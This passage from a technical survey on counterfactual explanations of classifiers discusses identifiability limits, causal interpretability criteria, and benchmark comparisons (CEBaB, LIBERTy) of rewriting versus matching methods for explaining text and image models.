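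*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) describes a known structural causal model with additive noise as a strong assumption. Bjøru and colleagues note that earlier methods for explaining image classifiers learned their structural functions under similar assumptions. The Gumbel method for language models involves a similar choice, because other ways of turning random numbers into tokens give the same probabilities but different counterfactual texts.

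Fitting a more flexible model doesn't avoid the choice. Urbaniak and colleagues avoid assuming monotonicity by simulating both outcomes in a fitted causal model, but acknowledge that identification then depends on the model. A neural network that can represent any structural function can represent many that fit the data equally well. Their method takes a Bayesian average over the possible models, but if two models fit all possible data equally well, no amount of data will change the relative weights the researcher gave them at the start.

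### How LEWIS uses the limits

LEWIS, the system for explaining decisions such as loan approvals, works on tables, where each concept is a column and no generator is needed. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* says that requiring the structural functions is impractical and assumes only that the user knows the graph. It then derives bounds like those of Tian and Pearl for any group of people who share given characteristics.

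The scores that LEWIS reports are nevertheless single numbers, because it assumes that raising an attribute from a lower value x′ to a higher value x never turns an approval into a refusal. Without common causes to adjust for, the score is

sufficiency = [P(approved | x) − P(approved | x′)] / P(refused | x′)

If a bank approves 80% of applicants with a good credit history and 50% of those with a poor one, the score for improving the history, assuming monotonicity, is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Without that assumption, the score could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, so the reported score is the lower limit.

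Some attributes, such as the purpose of a loan, have no natural order. LEWIS orders their values by comparing the black box's outputs. It then treats a purpose that does better on average as one that never hurts any applicant, which is a much stronger claim. For one refused applicant, LEWIS gives a 28% probability of approval if the purpose had been furniture.

LEWIS is more cautious when it gives advice. It searches for the cheapest change that satisfies

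P(approved | new values) ≥ P(approved | current values) + α × P(refused | current values)

among people who share the characteristics that the change can't affect. If the bank approves half of the people with the applicant's current values, and α is 0.9, the new values must have an approval rate of at least 95%. This condition keeps the lower limit of sufficiency at or above α, so the advice doesn't depend on monotonicity. In a test on 1,000 simulated refusals, every recommendation had a true sufficiency above 0.9. This is a good use of limits, because someone deciding whether to act needs to know the worst case more than the exact probability.

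Another simulation tested what happens to the scores when monotonicity fails. They stayed within 5% of the true values as long as fewer than a quarter of the approved people with the lower value would have lost their approval with the higher one. That result can't hold in general. Write v for the share who would have lost it. Without hidden common causes, the score is too low by

v × P(approved | x′) / P(refused | x′)

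In the credit-history example, a v of 0.25 would raise the true sufficiency from 0.6 to 0.85. Outside a simulation, nobody can measure v, because it depends on both outcomes for the same people.

### When is an average a poor substitute?

When the range is wide, a researcher may prefer the interventional answer, which requires no structural functions. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) offers both counterfactual and interventional advice. The counterfactual version, for individuals, needs a full SCM, while the interventional version, for groups of similar people, needs only the graph and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

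The interventional probability that a young man would be grey if he were old is 0.226, whatever his hair looks like now. Using this probability as the counterfactual answer assumes that his present hair carries no information about his hair in old age. The error is at most about 0.003 if he isn't grey now, but could be as large as 0.774 if he is.

For the woman whom the classifier would have labelled old with probability 0.121, the interventional answer was 0.137, near the upper end of the interval. This will happen often with unlikely outcomes, because when t is small and the observation is typical, the interventional answer lies close to the upper limit, whereas monotonicity selects the lower one. The difference does not matter in her case, since the classifier would probably have got her age wrong under either answer.

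The average is the right quantity for forecasting an outcome nobody has seen yet. An adviser who meets a new school-leaver can correctly put their chance of a job at one half, with or without the training scheme. But if the school-leaver skips the scheme and comes back a year later without a job, one half is no longer a good answer to whether the scheme would have helped. Under one of the two models that fit the experiment, the scheme would certainly have helped, and under the other it certainly would not have.

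## Can a model be designed so that data settle the answer?

Data often cannot settle a counterfactual question about a classifier because changing one concept can change others. A designer can build the classifier to ignore those other concepts. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out when this is enough for data to settle the question, and what the tradeoffs are. Like the Causal Concept Graph Models of Dominici and colleagues, its design replaces the black box instead of explaining it.

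### One answer from every model that fits

Hwang and colleagues call their goal causal interpretability, which is a property of a class of models, such as all those that predict from pixels. A "model" here consists of the structural functions behind the concepts, the step from concepts to image, and the predictor.

Take any two models in the class that give the same joint distribution P(z, x, ŷ) over concepts z, images x and predictions ŷ. If every such pair also gives the same answer to a counterfactual question, the class is causally interpretable for that question. This is identifiability applied to a choice of design. The questions have the form

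P(ŷ if c′ | x)

where x is the observed image and c′ the new value of one or more concepts.

A model can meet the definition even if people cannot follow its reasoning or it performs poorly. For example, a predictor that labels everyone attractive meets the definition for every question.

### Why does no class of black boxes qualify?

Hwang and colleagues prove that the class of models that predict from the image is not causally interpretable, whatever the causal graph and whichever concept changes. In their example, one classifier of attractiveness responds to the smile, while another responds to a hidden variable that causes the smile and also leaves a trace in the image.

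Suppose a photographer turns on a green lamp whenever she wants someone to smile, everyone obeys, and the lamp leaves a glint in their eyes. Every smiling face then has a glint and no other face does, so the two classifiers give the same label to every photograph. Suppose both label a smiling man "attractive". If he had kept a straight face, the lamp would still have left a glint in his eyes, and the first classifier would have labelled him "not attractive" and the second "attractive". We could not tell which classifier we have from any number of ordinary photographs.

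### Why is predicting from concepts not enough?

This problem can remain even in a concept bottleneck model, whose final step uses only named concepts and has no access to the glint, because concepts can affect one another. Suppose that people have high cheekbones with probability 0.6 when they smile and 0.3 when they don't. Suppose also that a predictor labels a face attractive if it is smiling, has high cheekbones, or both. If a smiling man with high cheekbones were not smiling, the predictor would still label his face attractive only if he still had high cheekbones.

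In one causal model, the hidden factors that determine his cheekbones when he smiles are independent of those that determine them when he doesn't. His present face then carries no information about how his cheekbones would look without the smile, and the probability that they would still be high is 0.3.

In another model, people can have high cheekbones only if they have a certain hidden factor, which 60% of people have. When they smile, this factor is enough, so 60% have high cheekbones. When they don't smile, they also need a second factor, which half of people have, so the share is 30% (0.6 × 0.5). Both models therefore fit the data. But in this second model, the man must have the first factor because he has high cheekbones, so the probability that he would keep them if he weren't smiling is 0.5.

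The predictor is identical in both models, so knowing exactly how it works would not help settle the answer. The general limits for such questions allow any answer from 0 to 0.5.

### Use nothing that the change affects

Hwang and colleagues give a criterion for when data settle the question. Let c be the set of concepts that change, t the set that the predictor uses, and ND(c) the concepts that are not descendants of anything in c. The class of predictors that use t is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

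t ⊆ c ∪ ND(c)

The changed concepts take the values specified in the question. Their non-descendants keep the values they have in the photograph, because the intervention can't affect them. We therefore know all the predictor's inputs in the imagined world if it uses only these concepts. If it also uses even one descendant, we have the same problem as with the cheekbones.

It doesn't matter why a non-descendant correlates with the changed concept. In the example from Hwang and colleagues, gender and smiling share a hidden cause, but a person who stops smiling keeps their gender. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that, once explanations use features people can name instead of pixels, one can't assume that features and predictions have no hidden common causes. A designer who follows the criterion has the considerable advantage of not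 having to model these hidden causes.

When the criterion holds, the answer has a closed formula:

P(ŷ if c′ | x) = Σ P(ŷ | c′, t without c) P(t | x)

The sum runs over the possible values of t, and c′ matters only for changed concepts that the predictor uses. One network estimates the concepts from the photograph, the user overwrites those that change, and the predictor computes its output from the edited concepts. Suppose the predictor uses smiling and gender, and the first network gives a 0.9 probability that the smiling person in a photograph is a man. If the predictor gives unsmiling men a 0.4 probability of being attractive and unsmiling women 0.6, this person's probability of being attractive without the smile is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. This calculation needs no structural functions and no generator, so badly generated faces can't affect the result.

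Several sets of concepts can meet the criterion. For a question about smiling, the predictor could use smiling, gender or both. Hwang and colleagues prove that there is always a single largest set, even for a whole list of questions c₁, c₂ and so on:

largest set = ∩ (cᵢ ∪ ND(cᵢ))

For each question, the designer lists the changed concepts and their non-descendants, then keeps only the concepts that appear on every list. For the data to settle every answer, the predictor can use any or all of these concepts, but no others. So if a designer wants settled answers about changing each concept by itself, the predictor can use only concepts that no other concept in the graph affects.

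Questions about several concepts at once can be easier to answer. For a predictor that uses smiling, gender and cheekbones, "What if he had not smiled?" has no settled answer, but "What if he had not smiled and had had low cheekbones?" does, because it specifies the cheekbones.

### What does the restriction cost?

Hwang and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and the questions that data can settle. Giving the predictor another concept can remove questions from the settled list but never add any. Requiring data to settle another question can therefore shrink the largest set of concepts the predictor can use, but never enlarge it.

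In the cheekbone example, suppose that the rule for attractiveness also gives the true labels, and that 60% of people smile. A predictor that uses cheekbones can then be right every time. A predictor that doesn't use them can do no better than label everyone who isn't smiling "not attractive", which is wrong for the 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of people who have high cheekbones but aren't smiling.

Sometimes the restriction costs nothing. In the loan example from Beckers, the bank looks at income plus five times savings, and savings are three tenths of income plus an initial deposit. A predictor meant for questions about income therefore can't use savings. But it can use the deposit, and the rule

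2.5 × income + 5 × deposit > 225,000

gives exactly the same decisions. A designer who has to drop a concept should therefore look for measurements of its other causes.

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on BarMNIST, a set of 60,000 images of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar across the top. They know the true counterfactuals because they wrote the causal model. Each digit is either small (0 to 4) or large (5 to 9) and has one of two colours. Digit size and colour are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. Digit size does affect the bar, which appears above most large digits and few small ones. Size and colour are each coded as 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if they differ or if there is a bar. A random 10% of labels are then reversed.

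Four predictors were trained on different sets of features. For each set, the table gives the highest accuracy the published equations allow and whether data settle what would happen if the digit changed. The range in the third row accounts for an apparent misprint in the equation for the bar.

| Features used | Highest possible accuracy | Settled for a change of digit? |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, digit, colour | 90% | No |
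| Digit, colour | 85% | Yes |
| Bar, digit | 73–74% | No |
| Digit | 69% | Yes |

In the experiment, the predictor with all three features was the most accurate, and the one with only the digit was the least accurate. For a change of digit, the estimates were right for the two predictors that ignored the bar, but the estimate for the most accurate predictor had a large error. For a change of colour, which affects no other feature, the estimates were right for all four predictors. A second experiment, in which the bar affected the colour, showed the same pattern.

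The errors can be very large. Suppose a small digit has colour 1 and no bar. The digit and colour differ, so a predictor that has learned the rule outputs 1. If the digit had been large, it would have matched the colour, and the output would have depended on the bar. A bar would have appeared with probability about 0.9, so the predictor would probably still have output 1. Applying the closed formula anyway would leave the bar absent and give an output of 0.

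In this case, the general limits put the probability of a bar above 0.8, since nothing hidden affects both digit and bar. That would be good enough for many purposes, but the criterion is strict and distinguishes only between an exact answer and no answer. It also applies to whole classes of predictors, so a particular predictor can have a settled answer even when its class does not. For example, under the rule for attractiveness, an unsmiling person who smiled would be labelled attractive whatever happened to their cheekbones.

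### Smiling in CelebA

Hwang and colleagues trained a predictor of attractiveness on CelebA, a dataset of real photographs. They assumed from common sense that smiling affects cheekbones and whether the mouth is open, so their predictor used only smiling and gender. They compared it with one model that also used cheekbones and another that also used both cheekbones and whether the mouth is open.

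Adding a smile consistently raised the attractiveness predicted by Hwang and colleagues' own predictor, but often didn't with the comparison models. They count this match with human intuition in their predictor's favour, but it is weak evidence, because an accurate explanation of a strange model should also seem strange.

The design may also explain the consistency. The final step was a linear classifier, and if it used plain concept values, adding a smile would move every face's score in the same direction. The comparison estimates presumably kept the cheekbones and mouth as they were in the photograph, which would amount to someone smiling without moving the rest of their face.

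Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true counterfactuals for CelebA. They used GPT-4o to draw the smiling versions of the faces, but only as illustrations. Running the comparison models on those pictures would have given a rough check on the estimates, subject to GPT-4o's own errors.

### Can we query an existing black box instead?

On a conference slide, Hwang and colleagues conclude that standard black-box and concept-based models "cannot answer their own counterfactual 'what-if' questions". This is too strong for someone who has access to the model. Their own proof for black boxes splits the answer into two factors:

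P(ŷ if c′, x) = Σ P(ŷ if x′) P(x′ if c′, x)

The sum runs over every image x′ that might have existed. The first factor is the classifier's response to x′, and the second is the probability of observing x when the image would have been x′ under the change. Anyone who can run the classifier can find the first factor, but the proof shows that data do not determine the second.

The formula that Bjøru and colleagues use for a single photograph divides into the same factors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the question of whether a language model's output would have differed if the prompt had been x′. Answering it requires only the first factor, because the question includes the new input.

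In the lamp example, we could edit the photograph to show a straight face with a glint in the eyes. Running the classifier on the edited image would show whether it responds to the smile or the glint. We still wouldn't know whether the glint would have remained without the smile. It would have remained if the lamp causes it, but disappeared if smiling causes it, perhaps because raised cheeks catch the light. Querying the classifier can't answer this question about faces and lighting. An auditor who has only a record of past images and labels would face both problems, and the theorem applies fully to that auditor.

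Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, show how much queries can reveal. They trained networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But after edits to a single digit, their outputs differed from labels based on its shape 26% of the time. Labels based on hue differed from the shape-based labels equally often.

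One method starts with a list of candidate accounts of what a network responds to. It picks an edit on which the candidates disagree, runs the network on the edited image and discards every candidate that doesn't match the output. It stops when no permitted edit can distinguish the remaining candidates. This took 13.6 edits per image on average, and the result was always correct if the true account was on the list. If it wasn't, the method could finish without any sign of a problem. When networks bypassed a part that every candidate relied on, 20 further random edits exposed 69% of the affected results as wrong. Testing a classifier on edited images is therefore a good way to learn how it responds, but some edits are worth reserving to check the conclusion.

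### What does the designer still have to know?

The criterion requires less causal knowledge than a full graph, but the designer has to know every descendant of the changed concept. If the designer isn't sure whether the change affects a concept, leaving that concept out is safer, because including an affected concept makes the formula's answers unreliable, while omitting an unaffected one only reduces accuracy.

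Some familiar cases are doubtful. Hwang and colleagues say that data also settle their CelebA predictor's answers about gender, because gender does not affect smiling in their graph. Bjøru and colleagues drew an arrow from gender to smiling. The data can't show who is right, but if Bjøru and colleagues are, data don't settle the answer to "What if she had been a man?" for a predictor that uses smiling.

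Concept leakage could also undermine the guarantee. Hwang and colleagues trained the network that estimates concepts together with the predictor. If that network's value for "smiling" also carries information about cheekbones, the predictor indirectly uses a descendant. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the estimated concepts carry over into the counterfactual answers, but leave this problem to later work.

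Even with perfect concepts, the design removes indirect effects from the predictor instead of estimating them. In the cheekbone example, the original predictor's chance of still labelling the smiling man attractive without his smile was somewhere between 0 and 0.5. A new predictor trained without cheekbones would give every unsmiling person a probability of 0.3, the average for people who don't smile. We would know exactly what the new predictor would have predicted for the man without his smile, but we would have learned nothing about the original predictor.

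In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) instead arrange the concepts inside the predictor according to a model of real-world causes. Such a predictor can keep cheekbones as a concept and let them respond to a smile, but data then can't settle how they would respond in a particular person.

Designing a model for one kind of explanation can also change what it relies on. In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a second set of concept values that would lead to a different label chosen by the user. These contrastive examples, which are not based on a causal graph, produced the requested label 98.5% of the time on average across three image collections. On a version of one collection in which colour was strongly correlated with the label, the average effect of colour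 on the prediction was 0.17 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.02 for theirs. The smaller effect is probably an improvement, but finding out how the standard model treats colour would still require examining the standard model.

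## How accurate are explanations when the true counterfactual is known?

A counterfactual explanation of an existing model predicts its output on an input that never existed. Checking the prediction requires that input, which is usually unavailable. For example, we can't get the review a diner would have written if the food had been worse. Researchers have therefore created ground truth in two ways. Some pay people to edit real texts. Others design the whole process that generates the data and run it twice to get both versions, as Hwang and colleagues did for images with BarMNIST.

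Methods rank differently under the two approaches. Rewriting the text with a language model was more accurate than every form of matching on the main benchmark of edited texts, but less accurate than all of them on the main benchmark of generated texts.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues released CEBaB, the benchmark of edited texts, in 2022. They began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Crowdworkers edited each review to change what it said about food, service, ambiance or noise, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five crowdworkers then checked each edit, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

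They scored explanations as Wu and colleagues later did, by comparing the predicted change in a classifier's outputs with the actual change for the edited review. They tested six published methods against a simple baseline that matches reviews on their concept labels. For a classifier built on BERT, only two of the six equalled the baseline on any measure, and TCAV and the related method ConceptSHAP were not among them.

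An edited review shows what a crowdworker thinks the diner would have written. A diner who had just eaten terrible lobster might also have been harsher about the waiter, but the crowdworkers had instructions not to change what the review said about him. CEBaB's reference answers are therefore closer to direct effects than to total effects.

### Putting concepts in the right order

Some methods score concepts on a scale of their own, so their scores can't be compared with effects directly. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, proposed a weaker requirement that such methods can also meet. A method is order-faithful if, for any two concept changes,

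E[score of change 1] > E[score of change 2] if and only if effect of change 1 > effect of change 2

where the effects are average effects on the model's output. If a method ranks experience above gender for a hiring model, experience must really have the larger effect.

They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement. They define an approximate counterfactual as a text x̃ for which

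f(x̃) = f(x′) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

where f is the model and x′ the true counterfactual text. The errors cancel on average, so the expected score equals the average effect and the order must be right.

The second half of the theorem concerns methods that use only the texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the concept in question. For any such method, some slightly different world makes it rank two changes wrongly. Suppose that one change raises the output by 5 points and another by 3, and the method ranks them correctly. Now add a hidden factor that is present exactly when the first concept has its old value. Replace the model with one that adds 4 points for the old value and subtracts 4 for the hidden factor. In ordinary data the two adjustments always cancel, so the method sees the same outputs and gives the same ranking. But changing only the concept now removes 4 points, and its effect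 falls from 5 to 1, which is below 3. (The published proof has these two signs the wrong way round, but swapping them repairs it.)

The first half assumes that the errors average zero. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to correct typos, which breaks that assumption. The theorem also covers only averages, so a method can be order-faithful and still rank the concepts wrongly for most individual texts.

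### Rewriting beats matching on CEBaB

Gat and colleagues compared rewriting with matching for five classifiers and 24 concept changes. Their error scores average three distances that Abraham and colleagues had used separately. If t is the true change in the model's class probabilities and p the predicted change, the error distance is

⅓ × [ ‖t − p‖ + (1 − t·p / (‖t‖ ‖p‖)) + | ‖t‖ − ‖p‖ | ]

The first term measures the overall difference between the true and predicted changes, the second compares only their directions, and the third compares only their sizes. Suppose the true change is (0.4, −0.4, 0). A prediction of (0.2, −0.2, 0) has the right direction but half the size, and its error is 0.19. A prediction of (−0.4, 0.4, 0) has the right size but the opposite direction, and its error is 1.04.

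| Source of the changed review | Error with one text | Error averaging ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, shown three human edits | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match by an encoder trained on ChatGPT's rewrites and on good matches | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match on predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
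| Match by an encoder trained to predict the star rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Every kind of rewriting beat every kind of matching, and averaging ten texts helped all the methods. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster.

A second test gave the same ranking. It used tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change, and the concepts were the writer's age, gender and job. ChatGPT's rewrites had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. But GPT-4 wrote the reference texts from nearly the same instructions that ChatGPT received, so the test may have measured how similarly two OpenAI models edit a tweet.

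### Texts from an invented causal model

Toker and colleagues avoid editing altogether in LIBERTy, released in January 2026. Their SCMs produce concept values, and GPT-4o turns these into text.

| Texts | What the explained model predicts | Some of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses | No violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence | Gender, age, race, department |
| Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Headache, fever, sensitivity to light |
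| Statements by job applicants | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | Gender, race, education, work experience |

Each graph has at least eight concepts, counting the label, whereas CEBaB has four that don't affect one another. The disease causes the symptoms in the medical graph, while the concepts cause the label in the other two.

The structural functions are simple sums with random noise. For job applicants,

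education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + u

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. The concepts on the right are also coded as whole numbers, and u is the exogenous variable. Take a Black woman of 40, with codes of 0 for race, 1 for age group and 0 for gender. If her u is 0.8, the sum is 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she were a man, gender would be 1 and the sum 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's. Education feeds into work experience by a similar formula. If the noise term there is 0.5, the change of gender also raises her experience from 6–10 years to 11–25.

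Two more exogenous variables, a persona and a template, add variety to the texts. The persona supplies details such as the applicant's reasons for choosing a career and a family anecdote, and the template supplies the structure of a real text. The original and its counterfactual share both. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most likely next token. There are therefore no random draws to hold fixed, and the SCM determines the counterfactual text exactly.

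This gave 3,247 pairs of texts, most of them 300 to 350 words long. Thirteen annotators checked a sample. They found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the job applications, so some of GPT-4o's statements left out facts about the applicant.

### The scores on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They trained three small models (DeBERTa, T5 and a version of Qwen-2.5) on the generated texts and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. They report the same error distance and a version of order-faithfulness for single texts. This version compares two changes to the same text, one class at a time. The score is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly identifies which change raises the class's probability more. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5 if there were no ties.

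The table leaves out ConceptSHAP, which only ranks concepts for a whole dataset. Lower errors and higher order-faithfulness are better.

| Method | Error, all data | Order, all data | Error, nurses | Error, medical | Error, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match by an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Match on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
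| Match on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Match by a sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Match by an encoder without extra training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Rewrite by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Linear concept erasure | – | – | – | 0.65 | – |

Linear concept erasure estimates a concept's effect by removing the concept's direction from a network's activations and comparing the outputs. It makes sense only when a concept can be absent, like a symptom, and it requires access to the network, so Toker and colleagues tested it only on the medical posts and the three small models. Its order-faithfulness was 0.46, compared with 0.47 for rewriting and 0.79 for the best of the matching methods on the same posts and models. Rewriting had an error of 0.59, and the best matching method had an error of 0.29.

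Ranking concepts over a whole dataset gave similar results. Depending on the dataset, the best matching method put 78% to 88% of concept pairs in the right order, while rewriting got 48% to 77% right. ConceptSHAP got 33% to 45% right, which is worse than guessing.

For Llama-3.1 on the medical posts, rewriting scored only 0.10 on order-faithfulness for single texts. Random errors would give a score near 0.5, so either the errors were systematic or ties counted as wrong answers. Toker and colleagues do not discuss this low score.

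### Why did the ranking reverse?

Toker and colleagues think rewriting scored well on CEBaB because it imitates the people who wrote CEBaB's edits. When asked to change one thing, people and language models both make the smallest edit that works. In LIBERTy, the correct text depends on the structural causal model, which the rewriting model has never seen.

The CEBaB scores are consistent with the first part of this account, since rewriting improved each time exposure to human edits increased. But good examples would help a rewriter even if the edits were perfect counterfactuals, so this isn't proof.

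The second part of the explanation, that Gemini didn't know how concepts affect one another, fits the results less well. If that were why rewriting failed, it should have done best on the medical posts, where only two of the seven symptoms affect another symptom, but it did worst there. The two methods that match on concepts look for a text in which all the *other* concepts stay the same. To change a female applicant's gender, they would choose a man with the same education, although the SCM might have given him more. These methods ignore the causal graph and still beat a rewriter whose instructions listed the concepts that might change. When Toker and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the job applications, the average errors ranged only from 0.54 to 0.59. They describe the most causally detailed instructions as the best, but those had the third-lowest average error.

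A simpler explanation is that the matched texts and the true counterfactuals have the same author. GPT-4o wrote the originals, the counterfactuals and all the candidate matches, using the same kinds of template and persona, while Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the rewrites. Toker and colleagues also mention that matching benefits from candidates produced by the same process. This advantage may be especially large for the three small models, which were trained on GPT-4o's prose and could respond to its stock phrases. But on the medical posts, rewriting had its largest errors for Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which were not trained on these texts, so this explanation is also incomplete.

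The reference texts also change more than a careful editor would. In one published pair, an applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium and every other listed concept stays the same, yet the new statement adds that she has led teams and made clients' brands more visible. Under LIBERTy's definition this is correct, because GPT-4o is part of the SCM and writes this when the background changes. A rewriter that doesn't change her career will therefore get the effect wrong, even though most people would say its version better answers "What if she had come from a better-off family?"

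Averaging may account for some of the gap. Toker and colleagues average the model's outputs over three matches for each prediction, but don't describe doing the same for rewrites. However, averaging ten of ChatGPT's rewrites on CEBaB lowered the error only from 0.32 to 0.29, so averaging is unlikely to be the main cause.

### The puzzle of the best method

The best-performing method on LIBERTy uses an encoder trained to predict the label. On CEBaB, a similar method that used a single match did no better than picking a random review. This is to be expected because such an encoder places texts with the same label close together. When it is used to find a review with worse food, it will tend to return one with the same star rating, which must be more positive about something else. The classifier then gives both reviews similar scores, so the predicted effect is close to zero. For all five classifiers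 that Gat and colleagues tested, the method predicted the direction of changes less accurately than random matching did.

The same problem should arise on LIBERTy, yet this method's error for DeBERTa was only 0.16. Its encoder is a DeBERTa model trained on the same task as the model it explains, which may help, but choosing matches that are close in that encoder's representation should make the predicted effects smaller, not more accurate. The result needs replication before anyone chooses the method because of it. Matching on concepts also beat rewriting, so the reversal doesn't depend on this result.

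The reversal does not hold everywhere. For GPT-4o on the job applications, rewriting had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the trained encoder. It also ranked the concepts better over the whole dataset (0.75 compared with 0.64), but worse for single texts (0.60 compared with 0.65).

### Do the models follow the true effects?

LIBERTy can also show whether a model has learned the causal rules behind its training data. Toker and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to a concept by summing the absolute changes in its class probabilities when the concept changes, then averaging over texts. They calculate the true effect on the label from the SCM in a comparable way. This isn't possible for the medical posts, where changing a symptom doesn't change the disease.

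| Concept changed | True effect | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: gender | 1.27 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Nurses: race | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Nurses: department | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| Jobs: gender | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Jobs: education | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
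| Jobs: work experience | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Over all 15 concepts in the two datasets, the concepts' effects on the models' predictions differed from the true effects by an average of 0.16 for Qwen-2.5, 0.21 for DeBERTa and 0.31 for T5. Models that predicted labels more accurately did not reliably match the true effects more closely. On job applications, T5 was the most accurate, with 70% of labels correct, but the effect of work experience on its predictions was only about a fifth of the true effect. Qwen-2.5 came close to the true effect of experience but got only 49% of labels right. T5 may have relied on education, which tends to go with experience in these data.

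Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o were never given the invented rules, so there is no reason to expect their responses to follow them. Toker and colleagues note that both models responded weakly to race, gender and age, and suggest that developers had trained them to do so. The scores support this only in part. Llama-3.1 responded weakly to all seven concepts in the nurses' interviews, with scores between 0.21 and 0.23. GPT-4o responded more strongly to a nurse's race than any other model did, and more strongly than the SCM would justify. Its responses to an applicant's gender and age do look weak compared with its responses to education and experience, but it responded even less to professional certificates than to race.

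### What carries over to real texts?

Methods that rely on concept directions did badly on both benchmarks, regardless of how the researchers constructed the ground truth. This is the most reliable of these results, and it is consistent with the evidence from images that such directions mix concepts.

The high scores for matching are less likely to carry over to real texts. LIBERTy draws personas and templates independently of the concepts, so the residual factors satisfy the independence assumption. Real applicants with the same education and experience may differ in dialect, confidence or the school they attended, and these can vary with race or class. Matching would then mix the effects of these differences with the effect of the concept. Concepts are also less explicit in real texts than in LIBERTy's interviews, where nurses give their age, race and gender when asked. Models trained on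 only 500 texts identified the concept values in those interviews with 96% accuracy.

The right way to rewrite a text depends on which counterfactual the user wants. Someone auditing a hiring model may want to change only the stated gender and leave the career unchanged, and a minimal edit does that well. Someone who wants the total effect of gender also needs the rewrite to include its effects on education and experience, but no rewriter can infer the size of those effects from a single text. The researcher could calculate new concept values from an assumed SCM and give them to the rewriter, but the answer would then depend on that SCM.

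The models in both comparisons are no longer current. GPT-4o was the strongest model that Toker and colleagues explained, and ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the rewriting. Newer models would probably follow editing instructions more closely, which would help rewriting more than matching, but they still wouldn't have access to LIBERTy's invented functions.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses the medical posts with somewhat newer models, including Gemini 2 Flash and Qwen3-14B. It examines how a model organises concepts in reaching a prediction, a different question that is closer to the one Dominici and colleagues study. The model proposes its own concepts and rewrites each post in a chain of small steps. A rewrite is accepted only if the target concept changes as intended and no more than one or two others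 change with it. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. An algorithm then infers a graph from the accepted texts.

This filter could also improve rewriting as an explanation method, though here the same model both writes the text and checks whether it succeeded. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have no true graph for comparison, so they test whether each concept's inferred causes predict it well and whether the graph is stable. They also found that the models' concepts were similar for structured synthetic texts but differed for natural texts. A method that explains several models well on LIBERTy could therefore be less consistent on real reviews or job applications.

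## What can be reported when the assumptions cannot be verified?

Benchmarks such as LIBERTy and BarMNIST come with a known causal model. Someone explaining a real hiring model or age classifier has to assume a causal model and usually can't check it. They can still report how much the answer depends on their assumptions. The intervals for grey hair and makeup show this dependence for the structural functions, but computing them required assuming that the graph was correct and that there were no hidden common causes.

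### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail before a conclusion changed. In the studio example, pointy-looking noses were about 3.3 times as common among people with makeup (46%) as among people without it (14%). If makeup had no effect on noses, the studio could explain this difference only if studio photographs were at least 3.3 times as common among people with makeup as among people without it, and pointy-looking noses were at least 3.3 times as common in the studio as elsewhere. These ratios are 9 and 5, which are large enough for the studio to explain the difference. A researcher who doesn't know where the photographs came from can't calculate the ratios, but can ask someone who knows the collection whether ratios of at least 3.3 are plausible.

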